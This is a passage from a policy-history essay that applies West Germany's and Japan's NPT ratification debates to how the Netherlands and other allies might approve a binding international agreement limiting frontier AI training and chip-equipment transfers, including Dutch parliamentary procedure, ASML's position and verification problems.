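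Washington was careful not to appear to interfere. Miyazawa told the LDP officials that Kissinger regarded ratification as Japan's own decision, though an official added that the Americans were strongly interested in it. The party's vice-president had heard that it was a low priority for Washington. In these records, Washington used assurances much more than threats, although Japan's dependence on American protection may have made threats unnecessary.

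The Japanese case suggests that a Union-led government could eventually have joined the treaty too, if it had found terms that most of its sceptics would accept. This would probably have been harder for it than for Miki, because Japan's sceptics belonged to the governing party and had no separate organisation, whereas Strauss led his own party and could threaten to walk out with all 49 of its deputies.

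## Domestic approval of an AI restraint agreement in allied states

West Germany and Japan had to decide on a finished treaty that the United States, their protector, wanted them to join. Nobody has yet negotiated a comparable treaty on artificial intelligence, and the US government is not asking for one. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). West Germany's experience would therefore matter mainly if a later American government reversed this position.

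Under an AI restraint agreement, states would accept binding limits on developing or deploying the most capable AI systems. No author seems to have applied the West German ratification fight to such an agreement, so the parallels in this section are inferences, except where a named source draws one.

### What the proposals ask of allies

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles intended to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025,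 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit.

The draft also covers the hardware. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and inspected facility. The number follows from a simple calculation:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

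An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore train small models but would be too slow to train the forbidden ones.

Allies would face different duties depending on what they host.

| What the ally hosts | Main duties under the draft | Examples |
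|---|---|---|
| Makers of chip equipment | Obtain American and Chinese consent for transfers of AI chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan |
| Chip plants | Accept monitoring from fabrication to installation, and possible caps on output | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Data centres | Declare large clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and admit inspectors | Nearly every ally |
| AI laboratories | Stop large training runs and prohibited research, and report on related work | Britain, France, Canada |

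Several deadlines in the draft agreement run from its entry into force, but no article explains how states sign or ratify it, or how many must do so before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues discuss domestic law in the United States, where Congress passed legislation to carry out earlier treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to computing, and to use sanctions where these incentives fail. This is closer to Gerzhoy's account of coercing allies than to persuading a reluctant party in a governing coalition.

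Other recent proposals are looser. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures in September 2026. They wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). At the Security Council that week, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). These were appeals, without treaty text that a parliament could approve.

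### How the Netherlands would decide

The Netherlands matters because ASML, a company near Eindhoven, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. More than a third of its sales in 2024 went to China, although the Dutch government has never let it ship those machines there. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed Dutch licences to export some of its older machines. The government imposed that rule by ministerial regulation, after talks with Washington and Tokyo, without asking parliament to approve a treaty.

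The 2025 draft would go much further. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between two member states, would need the consensus of an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. China could therefore block ASML from delivering a machine to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could block a delivery to Shanghai. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which is much of what ASML's engineers do.

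Under Article 91 of the Dutch constitution, a treaty needs the prior approval of both chambers of parliament. Many treaties are approved tacitly, 30 days after the government presents them, unless a fifth of the members of either chamber (30 deputies in the House of Representatives or 15 senators) demand a vote. A treaty that restricted ASML would almost certainly prompt that demand, and it would also need domestic legislation.

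The government could not count on winning those votes. The cabinet that took office under Rob Jetten in February 2026 was a minority coalition of the social-liberal D66, the Christian Democratic CDA and the conservative-liberal VVD. The three parties had won 66 of the 150 seats in the House and 21 of the 75 in the Senate. GroenLinks–PvdA, the main alliance of the left, could have given them a majority in the House but would have left them three votes short in the Senate. The provincial assemblies elect a new Senate in 2027.

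| Actor | Could it block the treaty? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| D66, CDA and VVD | Yes, in practice | Any one of them could refuse and threaten to leave the cabinet |
| House of Representatives | Yes | Reject the approval bill |
| Senate | Yes | Reject the bill, but not amend it |
| European Union | Possibly | Withhold its own approval if the treaty covered matters in its powers, such as trade |
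| A fifth of either chamber | No | Force an open debate and vote |
| Council of State | No | Delay the bill while it prepares its advice |
| ASML and other firms | No | Lobby, go to court or invest elsewhere |

No single opposition party could block approval in the House, because the cabinet could seek votes on either side. This would put it in a stronger position than Kiesinger, whose government could be endangered by one small party. But each coalition party could still do what the CSU did, and the VVD, traditionally close to business, might have the strongest reason to.

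If parts of a treaty conflict with the Dutch constitution, each chamber of parliament must approve them by two-thirds of the votes cast, a requirement Bonn did not face in 1974. The draft treaty forbids teaching or publishing certain research, which opponents could say violates freedom of expression. If parliament agreed with them, 26 senators could defeat the treaty in a vote of the full Senate.

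ASML would have no vote, but ministers would listen to it. In March 2024 the Dutch government promised 2.5 billion euros for the Eindhoven region, mostly for housing, transport and training, after ASML suggested it might expand abroad. West Germany's nuclear industry had no such influence over its government, and in 1969 its representatives told Bonn that staying out of the NPT was inconceivable. ASML might well tell ministers that joining a treaty on these terms is inconceivable.

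The Dutch approval of the European Union's trade agreement with Canada also shows how long approval can take without anyone blocking it. The Netherlands signed the agreement in October 2016, but the House approved it only in February 2020, by 72 votes to 69, and the Senate in July 2022. The delay did little harm because most of the agreement already applied provisionally. A limit on AI training would be harder to apply provisionally because it would impose its main burdens at once.

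### The record of existing instruments

The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It does not limit how capable an AI system may be. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

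The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member and does not count toward those three, all of which were still missing after more than two years. The NPT required far more of its members and needed 43 ratifications, yet it entered into force within 20 months of opening for signature. The difference may reflect a lack of urgency rather than opposition, since the convention imposes few new duties and no superpower is urging governments to ratify it.

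The Netherlands has not signed the convention separately from the EU. The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The EU may therefore join the AI treaty before the Dutch parliament has voted on it.

The convention also left open what private companies must do. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its existing AI Act. This flexibility makes signing easier, but a restraint agreement could hardly allow it, because private companies do most of the training it would limit.

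The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 moved faster because it is only a declaration. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

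The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publication of non-sensitive results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadline and no limit on capability. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

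The Dutch government classifies the Paris Call as a "diplomatic statement". The text is not written as a treaty and has no ratification clause, so no parliament had to approve it. Its quick adoption is therefore very weak evidence of how a binding limit would fare in The Hague.

### The German objections, applied to AI

Mertes and Strauss objected that the NPT divided states into two classes. The AI draft would impose more equal duties, since its training limits and inspections would also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries alone would initially sit on the Executive Council, each with a veto, and inspectors representing both would have to approve every medium-sized training run in any member state. By contrast, the NPT gave its ordinary members an equal vote on whether to extend it.

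Scher and colleagues defend the two-country Council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities" and leave room for more members. They also warn that different inspection rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if states thought them unfair. President Macron has voiced a related worry about status. Global Times reports that he wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to examine the systems it uses without depending on a few private companies. He was not arguing against a treaty, but a Dutch or French critic could easily use his point against a two-country Council.

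Leaving would also be harder than under the NPT. The draft takes its wording about "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" from the NPT's withdrawal clause but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face "protective actions", which may include military strikes, if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. In 1969 Birrenbach asked where West Germany was supposed to withdraw to, and a Dutch deputy would have even more reason to ask that about the Netherlands.

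The commercial objection was fairly weak in Bonn but would be stronger in the Netherlands, because the AI draft restricts ASML's product and the research that improves it, though it permits specialised uses such as medical research and self-driving cars. Its drafters concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and might expose sensitive information. Trump, the president of the leading AI power, has made a version of the same complaint, telling the UN that his government would encourage the technology and "not rein it in".

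The drafters themselves make some of the criticism about undefined terms. They call their definition of AI "possibly too broad" and leave the exact meaning of "AI chips" to an annex. They define superintelligence operationally as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the numerical limits without permission is trying to build one. Those limits are much clearer than the term "control" was in the NPT.

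The draft would remain ambiguous about ASML's machines. It lets equipment for ordinary advanced chips move freely between members but restricts equipment for AI chips, and the same machine can make both. Such gaps come mostly from changing technology, whereas the one over "control" came from a disagreement between two powers. But Mertes's worry about Moscow's interpretation would apply more strongly here, because Beijing would have a formal share in deciding what the words mean.

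The procedure would also resemble Rusk's, who showed Article I to Moscow before showing it to the allies. Scher and colleagues offer, as one possible path, a staged plan in which the United States and China begin with bilateral steps and others join later. Amendments would take effect once the Council members agreed, without a vote by anyone else. Criticism of this exact kind is hard to find in the AI debate, perhaps because no government has proposed such a plan. By contrast, middle-sized countries signed the Paris Call, which neither superpower has signed.

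### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Scher and colleagues, whose draft relies on the comparison, also give some of the best arguments against it. They point out that the NPT limits a threat that already exists, and that it survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb. They think a treaty against superintelligence could not survive a single failure. If they are right, it would be far more dangerous for the Netherlands to stay out than it was for West Germany, and other states would have less reason to wait for the Dutch to join.

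Verification also differs, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and count a physical material, while AI inspectors would have to establish what a chip is doing. The same hardware can train a new model or run an old one. The technology for checking this remotely was not ready in 2025, and the drafters thought then that reliable versions might take another two to five years. Without it, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings that house the chips. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find.

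Verification could still work, since AI chips come from a narrow supply chain and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But Euratom had its own inspectors before the NPT existed, and it still took until 1973 to agree with the agency on how to divide the work. AI has no equivalent of either body. If the Netherlands did as West Germany did and refused to ratify until it had seen the inspection rules, it might wait for years.

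Companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips, and they signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which would be odd in a nuclear treaty. This weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because states also inspect private industry. The United States, as Scher and colleagues note, stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Researchers' knowledge is a larger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, who can change employers or countries much more easily than a reactor can be moved.

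The most serious difference between the two cases for ratification is the speed of technical progress. The draft uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After *t* years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore allow what originally took 3ᵗ × 10²⁴. West Germany took about 5.4 years from signature to ratification. After a delay of that length, a training limit set at signature would be almost 400 times too loose (3 to the power of 5.4), and even looser if progress were faster.

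The draft would restrict research to slow this progress, but the restrictions would not bind anyone before the treaty enters into force. It would also let the director of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, though a change would need the Council's agreement to last beyond 30 days. This would keep the limits current, but parliaments would be approving a treaty whose main limit others could change without their consent. As AI develops faster, a workable agreement has to delegate more power, which gives allied parliaments more reason to object.

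### Possible remedies

Early consultation is the easiest remedy. Washington could show the text to the governments of countries with essential firms before settling it with Beijing. Consulting West Germany early would have removed a fair grievance in 1966, although it would not have won over Strauss. The AI draft lets the Council invite other states to debate but gives them no vote. Consultation with the Netherlands would need to cover the rule on equipment transfers. The Dutch cabinet would also be wise to brief opposition parties, because it might need their votes in both chambers.

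Agreed interpretations can make a treaty acceptable when nobody wants to reopen its text. The American interpretations of 1967 did this for NATO, and a decision by EU leaders later did it for the Netherlands. In April 2016 Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum. Prime Minister Mark Rutte then obtained a legally binding decision by EU leaders that the agreement promised Ukraine neither membership nor military aid, and the Dutch parliament approved the agreement in 2017.

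Interpretations of an AI agreement would need to go further than the 1967 interpretations of the NPT. West Germany could accept Soviet silence on those because the NPT gave Moscow no power over West German reactors. Under an AI agreement, China's vote on the Council could stop an ASML delivery, so the Dutch would need China's written agreement on which machines the treaty covers, as well as a procedure for updating the list as the technology changed.

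Separate votes would let deputies accept one part of a package while opposing another, as the Bundestag's separate bills on the NPT and its inspection agreement did. Scher and colleagues already expect several agreements to cover the different parts of their plan. A Dutch government could present the limits on training first and the rules for chip equipment later, perhaps with compensation for ASML. But parliament might approve the training limits and reject the equipment rules, leaving the limits in place without the controls that make them enforceable.

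Executive agreements need little or no approval from the legislature. An American president can conclude one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty requires. Dutch law likewise exempts some treaties from parliamentary approval, including certain agreements that last no more than a year and those that carry out an approved treaty. Governments can also act under powers they already have, as the Dutch government did in 2023 when it required export licences for some of ASML's chipmaking machines.

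An executive agreement suits temporary measures, such as a one-year pause on certain exports while parliament considers a treaty. It suits lasting limits much less well, because a new cabinet could reverse it, existing law might not allow ministers to ban research or admit foreign inspectors, and angry deputies could still bring the government down. The strongest combination is probably a short-term executive agreement that freezes the activities most urgent to stop, followed by a vote on the permanent terms before the freeze expires. Allied parliaments would then debate the treaty with limits already in force, so the kind of delay that helped Strauss would hurt the treaty's supporters less.
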